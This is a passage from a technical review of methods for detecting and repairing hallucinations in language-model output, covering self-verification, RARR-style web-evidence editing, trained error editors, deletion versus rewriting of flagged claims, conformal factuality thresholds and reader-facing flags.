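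They also replaced the 20 new answers with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. The score hardly changed on the first test but rose from 53.2 to 65.3 on the harder one. On RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues ran SelfCheckGPT with three new answers for each text. Its F1 was 58.8%, about 20 points below that of the trained detectors that read the source.

### Questions answered apart from the draft

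Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues at Meta use more specific questions in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023). The model writes a draft, lists questions that would test its facts, answers them and revises the draft. In the paper's example, a user asks for politicians born in New York, and ChatGPT's list includes Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg. When asked directly where each was born, the model answers Chicago and Boston, and the final list omits both politicians. The model had the right information but did not use it when writing the first list.

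The draft can influence the answers if the model sees it while answering, so Dhuliawala and colleagues compared several arrangements. In the "joint" version, the model writes the questions and answers them in a single prompt that includes the draft. In the "two-step" version, the model answers the questions in a new prompt without the draft. In the "factored" version, it answers each question in a separate prompt, so that the answers can't influence each other either.

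On 56 requests for lists of people by profession and birthplace, Llama 65B's precision (the share of listed names that were right) rose from 17% to 29% with the joint version, 36% with the two-step version and 32% with the factored version. The two-step version cut the average number of wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the average number of right names from 0.59 to 0.38, a loss of about a third. On 418 questions that each had several short answers, F1 rose from 0.39 to 0.46 with the joint version and 0.48 with the factored version, with no overall loss of correct content.

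These gains depend on the model knowing the answer to the narrower question. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that the method may confirm a wrong draft in fields such as engineering, which need detailed and current information. Huang raises the same objection to self-checking in general.

### When a second look makes things worse

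A model that reviews its work without new information may also change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer, criticise their answers and try again. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8% to 41.8%, perhaps because the wrong options were plausible and being asked to review its answers encouraged it to switch.

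In a separate test, the researchers used the known correct answers to stop GPT-3.5 from revising answers that were already right. Its score on the everyday questions then rose to 89.7%. The model could often find a better answer when its first was wrong, but it could not reliably tell when it had made a mistake. Successful revision therefore depends heavily on the verifier, which is meant to detect those mistakes.

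The models in that study are old, and the tasks were mainly reasoning problems. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in newer models that answer questions about medical images. Six open models, tested on five datasets, each answered a question and then, in a fresh conversation, judged whether the proposed answer was correct. On average, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers.

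The damage grew when the verdicts were used as feedback. Over five rounds of checking and revising, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and accepted by the verifier. Most of these models are small, and medical images are especially hard. In a comparison of five of these models, wrong answers passed 22 to 34 percentage points less often on general subjects than on medical images.

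Zhao and colleagues studied a case in which the model has the source, but its draft affects how it reads that source. When Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model, described photographs without any correction, its rate of mentioning absent objects was 0.070 on a standard measure. The rate was 0.080 when the model used both the photograph and its own description to write feedback and revise. That rise is about as large as the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence by itself. A measure of how closely the descriptions matched human ones fell more clearly, from 0.588 to 0.528.

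Zhao and colleagues then had the model list the facts in the photograph and the facts in the description separately, so that the description could not influence which facts the model listed from the photograph. The rate returned to 0.070. Ranking the claims by risk and repairing only the riskiest lowered it to 0.050.

### Separate questions and different models

Defenders of self-checking can argue that these failures come from poor design. The data partly support their points that a model should be less likely to agree with a draft it can't see, and that a different model should make different mistakes.

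Hiding the draft from the model helped in the Chain-of-Verification tests and in the work on photographs, but it was not enough for medical images. When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and had the model answer the same question again, it gave the same or a compatible answer 79.0% of the time. This check worked less well than asking the model directly whether its answer was right. The model had misread the image, and it repeated the error when it read the image again.

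Asking a narrower question worked better. Jin and colleagues' remedy, MirageCheck, has the model answer again without access to its first answer, then turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question. If one answer places a shadow in the left lung and the other in the right, the question might be which side the shadow is on. A fresh copy of the model, given the image but neither answer, responds to this question. MirageCheck keeps the first answer only if that response supports it.

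MirageCheck accepted 39.5% of wrong answers on average, compared with 58.9% for the strongest rival method. The paper's abstract gives a smaller reduction, 14.6 points, than its results table implies. Balanced accuracy rose from 57.8% to 61.2%, which is still not far above guessing. MirageCheck kept the five-round loop from lowering average accuracy, but accuracy ended at 41.3%, almost exactly where it began.

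The best evidence for using a different model comes from the same study. Each of the six models was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of the others, even after Jin and colleagues allowed for some verifiers being more lenient and some errors more convincing. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for a model's own errors. At those ratios, a verifier that accepts half of another model's errors would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

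Adding a second model does not guarantee a good check, however. On RAGTruth, a method in which two language models cross-examine each other had an F1 of 49.4%, while a single prompt to GPT-4-turbo that included the source scored 63.4%. Copies of one model add even less variety. When Huang and colleagues had three copies of ChatGPT debate mathematics problems, producing nine answers, accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote among nine independent answers.

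*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, December 2026), a study by Meta and university researchers, gives the most favourable recent evidence for self-correction. The researchers had eight models write their reasoning as separate steps, find the first faulty step and start again from the one before it. The models located their mistakes more accurately this way than in continuous text. When an outside judge with the right answers told them which solutions were wrong, the method produced a "self-correction lift" of 15 to 31%. Without the judge, it matched or beat earlier methods that rewrite the whole solution, a weaker result because those methods can reduce accuracy. The models could often find and fix a mistake once they knew there was one, but they relied on the judge to tell them that.

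## Rewriting a passage to agree with evidence from the web

Neural Path Hunter could replace a wrong name with the right one only if a knowledge graph contained it. Most generated text is ordinary prose on subjects that no graph covers well. *RARR* (Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision; Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to such prose by using the web as the source. It takes a finished passage from any language model, searches for evidence, changes the parts that contradict it, and returns the revised passage with a short list of supporting extracts.

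### How RARR researches and edits a passage

Most of the steps are prompts to one large language model, Google's PaLM, which needed no extra training. The researchers wrote a few worked examples for each prompt. In one of them, a passage about the nose states that airflow switches between the nostrils about every 45 minutes during sleep. The procedure runs as follows:

1. PaLM writes questions that cover every point in the passage, such as how often the nostrils switch. RARR runs this step three times, with some randomness, and pools the questions.
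2. For each question, RARR retrieves five web pages through Google Search and cuts them into overlapping extracts of four sentences. A smaller model ranks the extracts by relevance, and RARR keeps the best one. Here it is an account of a 2016 study that found a switch about every two hours.
3. PaLM writes down the answer that the passage implies and the answer that the extract implies, then decides whether they agree.
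4. If they disagree, PaLM picks out the words that need to change and rewrites the passage, altering as little else as possible. "45 minutes" becomes "2 hours". RARR rejects the edit if it changes more than 50 characters, or more than half the length of the passage.
5. When it has worked through all the questions, RARR selects up to five extracts for an "attribution report". It chooses the set whose most relevant extracts, taken question by question, have the highest total relevance.

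Steps 3 and 4 run once for each extract, each time on the passage as edited so far. PaLM occasionally rewrote the passage as a paraphrase of the extract, and the size limit blocks such edits.

The corrected sentence in the nose example still begins "When you sleep", although the extract gives an average and does not mention sleep. Correcting one detail can leave the rest of a sentence without support.

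### Measuring support and preservation

Gao and colleagues score a repair on two measures. The first, attribution, is the share of sentences in the revised passage that the evidence fully supports. Human judges decide whether an ordinary reader would accept each sentence if it began with "according to this evidence". Each sentence scores 1 or 0, so one unsupported detail gives it a 0. A single extract has to support the whole sentence, but the sentence still counts as supported if another extract contradicts it.

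The researchers also built an automatic version of the human score to use during development. An entailment model estimates the probability that each extract supports a given sentence, and the sentence's score is the highest of these probabilities. The passage's score is the average of its sentence scores. The automatic scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the human scores, though they were sometimes high for sentences that people had rejected.

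Attribution alone is easy to game. An editor could discard the passage and paste in any web page that the search had found. Every sentence would then have perfect support, because the page supports itself, but the original answer would be gone. The second measure, preservation, penalises this:

preservation = intent × max(1 − edit distance ÷ original length, 0)

Intent is 1 if a judge finds that the new passage fully keeps the purpose of the old one, and 0 otherwise. Judges compare the type and amount of information and ignore changes to the facts themselves. Edit distance is the smallest number of single characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The overall score is the harmonic mean of attribution (A) and preservation (P), which is low if either of them is low:

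overall score = 2 × A × P ÷ (A + P)

The museum answer from the first section is 110 characters long. Changing "Thomas" to "Ellen" takes six single-character edits, so preservation is 1 − 6/110, or 95%. Attribution is 67%, because the visitor figure still has no support, and the overall score is 78%. Deleting the sentence about visitors as well would raise attribution to 100% but cut preservation to 58%, even if the judge decided the intent had survived. The overall score would fall to 74%. In this case, an editor scores higher by leaving an unsupported figure in place. Gao and colleagues accept that the two measures may not deserve equal weight in every use.

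To find out how good a score was possible, the researchers edited 30 passages by hand until the evidence supported every sentence. Preservation was 88%, which gives an overall score of 93.6.

### The comparison with EFEC and LaMDA

The tests used 150 passages of each of three kinds of text: PaLM's answers to factual questions from Natural Questions, PaLM's chains of reasoning for yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, and replies by LaMDA, Google's conversational model, to questions in the QReCC collection of dialogues.

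RARR had two rivals. Thorne and Vlachos had trained EFEC, a smaller model, on Wikipedia passages in 2021 to correct a claim using several pieces of evidence at once. It received the evidence that RARR had found. The other was LaMDA's own revision step. LaMDA normally drafts a reply, generates search queries from the draft, and writes a revised reply using the results. Gao and colleagues put the test passage in place of the draft. The figures are percentages from human judges, except that preservation also includes the edit distance:

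| Text | Editor | Attribution before | Attribution after | Intent kept | Preservation | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | EFEC | 35.4 | 48.3 | 16.0 | 10.4 | 17.1 |
| Factual answers | LaMDA | 18.3 | 30.4 | 26.0 | 21.1 | 24.9 |
| Factual answers | RARR | 35.4 | 43.4 | 90.0 | 83.1 | 57.0 |
| Reasoning | EFEC | 24.5 | 51.7 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| Reasoning | LaMDA | 15.8 | 27.0 | 40.0 | 33.7 | 30.0 |
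| Reasoning | RARR | 24.5 | 31.5 | 92.6 | 84.6 | 45.9 |
| Conversation | EFEC | 13.2 | 48.7 | 39.7 | 23.7 | 31.9 |
| Conversation | LaMDA | 16.0 | 27.1 | 21.3 | 12.0 | 16.6 |
| Conversation | RARR | 13.2 | 28.3 | 95.6 | 78.1 | 41.5 |

LaMDA's starting scores differ from the others because attribution depends on the evidence, and LaMDA ran its own searches.

EFEC made the largest gains in attribution on all three kinds of text, but usually by discarding much of the passage. One passage named the judge who headed an Indian pay commission, and stated that the commission was created in 2014 and, wrongly, that it reported in 2016. EFEC reduced this to one sentence about the commission's creation in 2014, which the evidence fully supported. LaMDA produced a chatty remark about minimum salaries. RARR changed 2016 to 2015 and nothing else.

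EFEC was trained on single sentences, which probably explains why it shortened longer passages, and LaMDA was not designed to preserve a text. Gao and colleagues therefore present the comparison as evidence that the older systems did not suit the task, not as proof that RARR is the best method. Huang still used the contrast with EFEC in 2026 to show that an answer can become better supported while losing what the user wanted from it.

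RARR's own gains were modest, and after its edits, fewer than half of the sentences in each kind of text had full support. The edited answers were still useful. When PaLM extracted a short answer from each revised passage, accuracy on the factual questions was about 5% higher than with the unedited text. All three editors lowered accuracy on the yes-or-no questions, by at most 2.6%.

These results date from 2022, and newer models would write, search and edit better. The correction stage of *FastDC* (2026), a system for running such checks faster, still follows the same sequence of asking questions, searching, checking and editing.

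### Searching with questions or with sentences

Writing questions takes extra work, so Gao and colleagues tested two simpler kinds of search. They used the automatic measure of attribution and measured preservation by edit distance alone. One of them, searching with the whole passage, did badly because the results seldom concerned the claims that lacked support. On the factual answers, editing with these results raised attribution by only 1.8 points, compared with 9.3 for the full system.

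On the factual answers, searching with each sentence of the passage worked nearly as well as searching with questions, with an overall score of 67.8 against 68.1. It worked slightly better on the reasoning but much worse on the conversations, where it scored 32.6 against 43.1, perhaps because a reply often makes little sense without the earlier turns. Searching with sentences also relied more on finding pages worded like the passage. Removing Wikipedia from the search results lowered the score on factual answers by 7.5 points with sentences and 3.8 with questions.

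Using a sentence as the search query can also bias the results towards pages that agree with it. One passage stated that Georgia is known as the Peach State but that California produces the most peaches. A search with that sentence found an article that repeated the claim about California, while a search with the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article that named South Carolina. After the search with the question, RARR had to edit the text, which lowered its preservation score. The search with the sentence missed the disagreement and required no edit, so it scored better, although the scores do not measure which article was right.

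Without the agreement test, PaLM ran the editing step for every extract. In one case, the passage stated that ocean currents had brought the crown-of-thorns starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. The extract was a general statement that ships' ballast water spreads invasive species and did not mention the starfish, but PaLM still changed "ocean currents" to "ballast water". On the factual answers, removing the test lowered preservation by 7.0 points and final attribution by 4.3 points.

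Model size mattered more for editing than for writing questions. The overall score on factual answers fell only from 68.1 to 67.4 when a version of PaLM about a ninth of the size wrote the questions, but it fell to 64.4 when the smaller model also did the editing.

### Where RARR's edits went wrong

The agreement test did not stop every bad edit. One passage correctly stated that the television series *In the Heat of the Night* had aired on NBC from 1988 to 1992. The search found an accurate page promoting much later reruns on the channel MeTV, and RARR replaced NBC with MeTV but kept the dates.

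Another error came from a correct edit, which raised attribution but made the passage's reasoning invalid. A model was asked whether Homer Simpson needs two hands to count to five, and it answered that he needs only one because he has five fingers. RARR found that characters in *The Simpsons* have four fingers on each hand and changed the number, but it kept the conclusion that Homer could count to five on one hand. Guan and colleagues' KGR, described earlier, could catch this kind of error in a second round, but RARR goes through its questions only once.

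RARR also tends to keep claims for which it finds no support. Some of these, such as "I agree", need no support, but others are hallucinations. The agreement test checks whether an extract conflicts with the passage, so it may miss an invented detail that no web page mentions. Deleting unsupported claims would remove such details, but it would also remove any true claims for which RARR found no support.

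Searching was hardest for people and events that few pages cover. A search for where a storm victim named John Doe lived, for example, could return pages about a different John Doe. On summaries of news articles, attribution fell from 18.3% to 16.9% by the automatic measure. On long explanations for a general audience, it barely improved, from 18.5% to 18.9%. Many of these explanations contained opinions, and some rested on a false premise and needed rewriting from the start, which the size limit prevents.

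### Editors trained on inserted errors

RARR needs a very large model for most of its steps. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) instead introduces FAVA, a smaller model trained to do the editing. FAVA takes a passage and the documents found by a search, marks the errors, labels each by type and suggests corrections.

The labels matter because different errors need different repairs. FAVA distinguishes six types:

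- a wrong name, date or other single item
- a wrong relation between items
- a sentence that the evidence contradicts as a whole
- an invented person or thing
- an opinion
- a factual statement that no evidence supports or contradicts

Changing a phrase usually fixes the first two types. The other four often require removing all or part of a sentence, which a system built for minimal edits does poorly. Students annotated 600 answers from ChatGPT and two versions of Llama 2, and 48.3% of the errors they marked were single wrong items, such as a name or date. A checker that can only swap names and dates would therefore have no suitable repair for about half of the errors.

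To create training data, Mishra and colleagues had ChatGPT and GPT-4 insert errors of each type into correct passages. FAVA then learned to restore the original passages. The 35,074 examples resemble the ones Dziri and colleagues made for Neural Path Hunter's critic, but their errors are far more varied. Both sets share the weakness that inserted errors may differ from those that models make on their own.

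FAVA's edits raised FActScore, the share of supported facts, by 4.4 points for text from Alpaca 7B, 9.3 for Alpaca 13B and 3.3 for ChatGPT. FActScore doesn't measure how much of the original text is preserved, so deleting difficult statements would also raise it. *FRED* (2025) fine-tunes small models to detect and edit errors. On FAVA's data, its fine-tuned version of Microsoft's Phi-4 detected errors better than OpenAI's o3.

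### Searching with claims again

FIDES, a 2025 system by Yan and colleagues, searches with claims instead of questions. Its agreement test and edit step are modelled on RARR's. It combines the extracts for all the claims in a sentence into one body of evidence, which helps when one source supports half of the sentence and another supports the rest.

They also added a measure of evidence precision, the share of the retrieved text that supports at least one sentence of the answer. Without it, a system can improve its attribution score just by attaching more extracts. On Natural Questions, with GPT-3.5 used for every step, the harmonic mean of attribution and evidence precision was 0.714 for FIDES and 0.534 for their own run of RARR. When they replaced the claims with questions and left the rest of FIDES unchanged, it scored 0.602.

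Almost all of this advantage comes from the search. Before any editing, attribution was 0.665 with FIDES and 0.508 with RARR. Editing added 0.016 for FIDES and 0.048 for RARR. In some tests, editing with FIDES lowered the scores. Yan and colleagues report "abnormal editing" rates of 20% for Llama 3 70B and 43.75% for GPT-3.5. They mark whole test runs as abnormal, so these rates are probably not shares of individual edits.

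The test also cannot rule out the problem in the peach example. Using a claim as a search query may return pages that repeat the claim, and both of FIDES's measures give higher scores when the evidence agrees with the answer. Neither measures preservation or would reveal a better source that the search had missed.

*CounterRefine* (2026) also searches with a drafted answer, but treats the draft as a hypothesis to test. After the search, a model can only keep or revise the answer, and fixed rules block revisions that lack support. The method handles short factual answers, where one wrong year makes the whole answer wrong.

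### Carrying a correction through the text

*SERC* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), which its developers tested directly against RARR, splits a draft into facts and runs one search for each sentence. The model corrects facts that the evidence contradicts and removes those for which it finds no evidence. It also updates any facts that depend on a corrected one, a step for problems like the one in the Homer Simpson passage. It then rewrites each sentence from the resulting facts without seeing the original, so that it cannot copy the error from the old wording.

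In one example, the draft describes the rugby player Josh Mansour as a cricketer known for fast bowling. A local edit might correct only the sport, producing a rugby player known for fast bowling. SERC changes both parts, crediting him with strong ball-carrying instead. A new detail like this needs its own evidence, because a model could easily supply one that merely suits the sport.

SERC also checks at the start whether the draft and the search results are about the same person. If they are not, it discards the draft and writes a new one from the evidence, which RARR cannot do. Without this check, a draft that had confused an ornithologist with a footballer became a biography of a "Brazilian ornithologist and former attacking midfielder".

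Kim and colleagues tested the systems on biographies and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions:

| Model | Text | Supported facts | Facts per biography | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Draft | 59.8% | 23.9 | 50.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | After RARR | 80.0% | 23.0 | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | After SERC | 85.7% | 18.5 | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Draft | 48.5% | 21.2 | 67.5% |
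| Qwen2.5 14B | After RARR | 76.5% | 21.2 | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | After SERC | 81.5% | 22.5 | 85.0% |

SERC has the higher share of supported facts with both models, but with Llama this is partly because its biographies contain fewer facts. Multiplying the averages for Llama gives roughly 18 supported and 5 unsupported facts per biography after RARR, and 16 and 3 after SERC. A reader might prefer RARR's biographies for the extra information, or SERC's if avoiding errors matters more. With Qwen, SERC's biographies have more supported facts and fewer unsupported ones.

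In Kim and colleagues' own figures for Llama, SERC used more tokens per answer than RARR (39,492 versus 29,658), although they describe it as needing less computation than exhaustive methods such as RARR. The 45.6% saving they report is relative to a version of SERC that checks every fact separately.

*FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness of RARR, which does not test whether an edit improved the passage. The system gives the editing model all the evidence connected to each false claim, including any that supports it. It then scores the new text and keeps it only if the share of supported claims has risen. The cycle repeats until the score reaches a chosen threshold or stops improving. In the paper's example, the score rises from 0.42 to 0.93, with one incorrect claim left. The same checker, FactReasoner, guides the edits and measures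 the result, so these scores have the same weakness as those based on Neural Path Hunter's critic.

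## Choosing between deleting, quoting and rewriting

Once a verifier has flagged a claim, a checker can delete it, replace it with words from the source, or have a model rewrite it. In the museum answer, the verifier flags "Thomas Marsh designed the building." Deleting the sentence leaves the reader without the designer's name. Quoting the notice's sentence supplies the name, Ellen Marsh, but also adds who paid. Rewriting gives "Ellen Marsh designed the building", which is the best result if the model gets it right.

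With the visitor figure, which the notice does not mention, the checker can only delete the claim or mark it as doubtful.

### The Leiden comparison

In August 2026, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat compared the three repairs at Leiden University in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They started with the 2,700 test texts in RAGTruth, the corpus in which people had marked unsupported words. A detector based on Llama 2 flagged 916 of these texts, and a set of rules split the flagged texts into 7,926 claims. The verifier, Qwen2.5-32B, then took each claim with its source and output "yes" or "no" for whether the source supported it. A claim's score was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". All three repairs were applied to the same 3,014 claims, which had scored below 0.50.

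Deletion dropped all 3,014 claims. Quoting replaced a claim with the piece of source text that shared the most words with it, and deleted the claim if that text failed a check. Rewriting used a smaller Qwen model, and tried quoting and then deletion if the rewrite failed the check. The check rejected any new text with a number, date or name not in the source, and ran the verifier again on the rest.

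All three repairs delete many claims. The quoting version replaced 766 claims and deleted 2,248. The rewriting version rewrote 913 claims, replaced 459 with quotations, and deleted the other 1,642, more than half of the total.

Three language models then judged the 916 answers in each version. An answer counted as hallucinated if the judge found at least one unsupported passage in it.

| | Original | Deleting | Quoting | Rewriting |
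|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text kept | 100% | 64.3% | 74.8% | 80.1% |
| Claims kept | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Hallucinated, according to Qwen2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Hallucinated, according to Llama 3.1 70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Hallucinated, according to Gemma 2 27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

Deletion lowered the hallucination rate most and rewriting least with every judge, although the gap between quoting and rewriting was too small to be statistically reliable when Llama was the judge. The measure favours deletion because a single fault makes the whole answer count as hallucinated, and a shorter answer has fewer places for a fault to occur. RARR's preservation measure would penalise deletions.

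One of the flagged claims was "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source gives the possible prison term but not the date of the arrest. Deletion removed the whole claim. Quoting kept the supported half as "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison", and rewriting kept it as "She could face 15 years in prison". Deletion lost that half partly because the splitter had left two statements in one claim.

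One restaurant description claimed that the ambiance was classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements. Quoting replaced this claim with a complaint from the source that the menu was "too scattered and overwhelming". The replacement passed the check because it came from the source, but it has nothing to do with ambiance. In a set of computer instructions, rewriting corrected the name of a menu section, while deletion removed the whole step, which a reader would need to follow the instructions.

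### Why sound answers lost text

The system also edited answers that may have needed no repair. Human annotators had found no hallucination in 176 of the 916 answers. The detector had wrongly flagged these 176, and the system edited 83.5% of them, or about 147. On average, they kept 74.6% of their text with deletion and 90.0% with rewriting. The detector did not flag another 1,581 clean answers, so the system edited about 8% of all the clean answers in the test set.

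The cause was the verifier, which had a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.86. Mulakkayala and colleagues could match 6,921 of the claims to the human annotations. The verifier flagged 2,584 of these, including 1,549 that were supported, or about 27% of all the supported claims. If such errors are independent, an answer with eight supported claims has only an 8% chance of avoiding a flag (0.73⁸).

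A different threshold would not have solved this. Lowering it from 0.50 to 0.10 raised precision only to 0.46 and cut recall to 0.79. The same threshold also sent about half of the claims in answers to questions to repair, but only a third of those in summaries.

Some of the apparent false alarms may be errors that the annotators missed. Before any repair, the three judges labelled between 74% and 98% of the 176 clean answers as hallucinated. But the judges may be too strict, and their labels agreed only weakly with the human ones.

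Their estimates of how much the repairs helped also differed. Deletion lowered the hallucination rate by 39 points according to Qwen, 26 according to Llama and 4 according to Gemma. Qwen was also the verifier, so its figure may be too high. No person rated whether the repaired answers were useful, complete or easy to read. "Text kept" does not measure this either, since it counts the irrelevant sentence about the menu as a success. The comparison is good evidence that making the remaining text better supported means losing content, but it doesn't show which repair readers would prefer.

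### Setting the deletion threshold with a guarantee

Mulakkayala and colleagues fixed the threshold at 0.50 in advance, and it is impossible to tell from that number how many repaired answers will still contain an error. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) shows how to choose a threshold that keeps the share of answers containing errors below a set limit. The method, conformal factuality, adapts conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses labelled examples to control how often a model's output is wrong.

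The method needs a calibration set, a sample of answers whose claims people have labelled as supported or unsupported. It also needs a score for each claim, with higher scores for claims that seem more likely to be supported. The score could be the verifier's probability, but Mohri and Hashimoto had the most success counting how often the claim recurred in five new answers to the same question.

Each calibration answer then gets a score of its own:

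rᵢ = the highest score of any unsupported claim in answer i

An answer's score is the lowest threshold that removes all its unsupported claims. Suppose the claims in the museum answer have invented scores of 0.95 for the opening date, 0.60 for Thomas Marsh as designer and 0.10 for the visitor figure. The answer's score is 0.60, because keeping only claims that score above 0.60 removes the two unsupported ones, the designer and the visitor figure. An answer with no unsupported claims needs no filtering, so its score is minus infinity.

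For n calibration answers and an allowed error rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest of these scores, where

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 99 calibration answers and an allowance of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. The operator sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. If that score is 0.72, the filter deletes every claim scoring 0.72 or less from a new answer. An answer whose claims score 0.91, 0.78 and 0.55 would lose only the third.

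The new answer also has a score rᵢ, but it is unknown because nobody has labelled the answer's claims. If the new question comes from the same mix as the calibration questions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th calibration score. In those cases, the filter removes every unsupported claim, because they all fall at or below the threshold.

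This also sets a minimum size for the calibration set. With 99 answers, the strictest possible allowance is 1%, which uses the highest of the 99 scores. With a stricter allowance, k would be 100, and the only safe course would be to delete everything.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that at least 90% of filtered answers will contain no unsupported claim, on average over similar questions. It doesn't mean that a particular answer has a 90% chance of being right, or that 90% of its claims are supported. Suppose four-fifths of the questions are about well-known people, and 97% of the filtered answers to them contain no unsupported claim. The rest are about obscure people, and the figure for those is only 62%. The average is 90%, so the guarantee holds, even though answers about obscure people are much less reliable than that. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable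 LLM Responses* (2026) addresses this by calibrating so that the guarantee holds separately for each group of questions.

The average is also taken over possible calibration samples, so an operator who calibrates once on a small sample may end up well below the target. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 labelled answers into halves for calibration and testing. The share of error-free answers was close to the target on average, but it varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

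The guarantee holds even if the scoring method is poor, but the filter deletes more. If false claims often score as high as true ones, the threshold has to be high, so the filter also deletes many true claims.

### How much text survives

Mohri and Hashimoto tested filtering with GPT-4 on 50 questions from each of three sets and labelled the claims themselves. On biographies, where most of the original answers contained at least one error, filtering raised the share of answers without errors to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. In one biography of a Canadian journalist, it removed the date and place of birth but kept the newspaper work and the books. On questions people had typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of answers without errors by about 15 percentage points.

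Later tests show a higher cost at strict targets. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, applied the method to GPT-6 Luna, which could search up to three times before it answered. These are approximate results for every 100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries:

| Target | Answers with no unsupported claim | Answers with an error | Empty answers | Claims kept |
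|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 65 | 35 | 0 | 100% |
| 80% | 62 | 17 | 21 | 63% |
| 90% | 43 | 8 | 49 | 36% |
| 95% | 15 | 2 | 83 | 11% |

An empty answer contains no unsupported claims, so it counts towards the target. The 80% setting seems reasonable because it halves the number of faulty answers and loses few good ones. At 95%, the filter meets its target mainly by returning empty answers, and only 15% of answers are both non-empty and free of errors, compared with 65% without the filter. The loss was smaller on the trivia questions in TriviaQA, where 51% of answers still had some content at the 95% target.

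Two features of the experiment probably made the loss worse. Rehman and Yeh calibrated on only 30 answers at a time, so the 95% threshold was the highest score in each set. A single false claim with a high score could then remove most later answers. They also scored claims by their similarity to the retrieved passages, which is a weak test of support, as the claim about Thomas Marsh shows.

*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, shows that the headline figure can be misleading. With GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions, 96.4% of filtered answers met the standard at the 95% target, but only 9.7% of the answers had any content, and more than a quarter of those contained an unsupported claim.

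Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, therefore propose reporting how many answers are empty and how many of the rest contain no errors. They also measure whether a filtered answer still contains enough correct information to answer the question. Larger scoring models did not reliably do better on these measures. A small entailment model matched or beat the language models as a scorer, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

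### When the questions change

The argument about the 100 places in the ranking works only if the new answers resemble the calibration answers. A new type of question, a new writing model or a different way of splitting text into claims can break this assumption.

Chen and colleagues tested this by using thresholds based on Mohri and Hashimoto's labelled GPT-4 answers to filter answers from open models. The share of error-free answers could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems. Some entailment scorers met the target by deleting far more true claims, but they were less dependable with other models.

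In a second test, they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones after calibration. The share of error-free answers fell sharply as the number of false claims rose. Adding similar false claims to the calibration set restored the share to the target but left many more answers empty. An operator would also have to know roughly how many such claims to expect.

Anyone who uses a conformal threshold needs to label a fresh sample and recalculate the threshold whenever the model, splitter, source or audience changes. Between recalculations, an unusual number of empty answers is an easy warning sign to spot, but errors can also rise without it.

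### Flagging a claim without changing it

A checker can also leave the text unchanged and flag doubtful claims for the reader. A false alarm then takes some of the reader's time but removes no information, and the checker cannot make the text worse by changing it. The benefit depends on what readers do with the flags.

A single confidence label on a whole answer has little effect on how accurate people think the answer is. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or medication, in most cases with a sign of high or low confidence. People rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 out of 5 when the sign showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. Interviews suggested that one reason was that people understood confidence in different ways. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer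 was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source.

Marking individual phrases gives readers something specific to check. In two experiments with 208 people, *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) found that participants preferred answers with every phrase coloured by its factuality score and said these were easier to check than plain text.

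Aids that make checking easier may not make it more accurate. *HoT* (2025) tested highlights on the facts that supported an answer. People reached a decision about 15 seconds sooner with the highlights. They judged 84% of the correct answers correctly but only 55% of the wrong ones, because the highlights tended to make an answer look right. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people check facts that a model had extracted from documents. People worked faster with the most relevant passages than with the full document, at about the same quality. A language model's explanation of whether the claim was supported also made them faster, but they relied on it too much and made more mistakes. A flag should therefore come with the relevant source passage, so that the reader can judge the claim without relying on the verifier.

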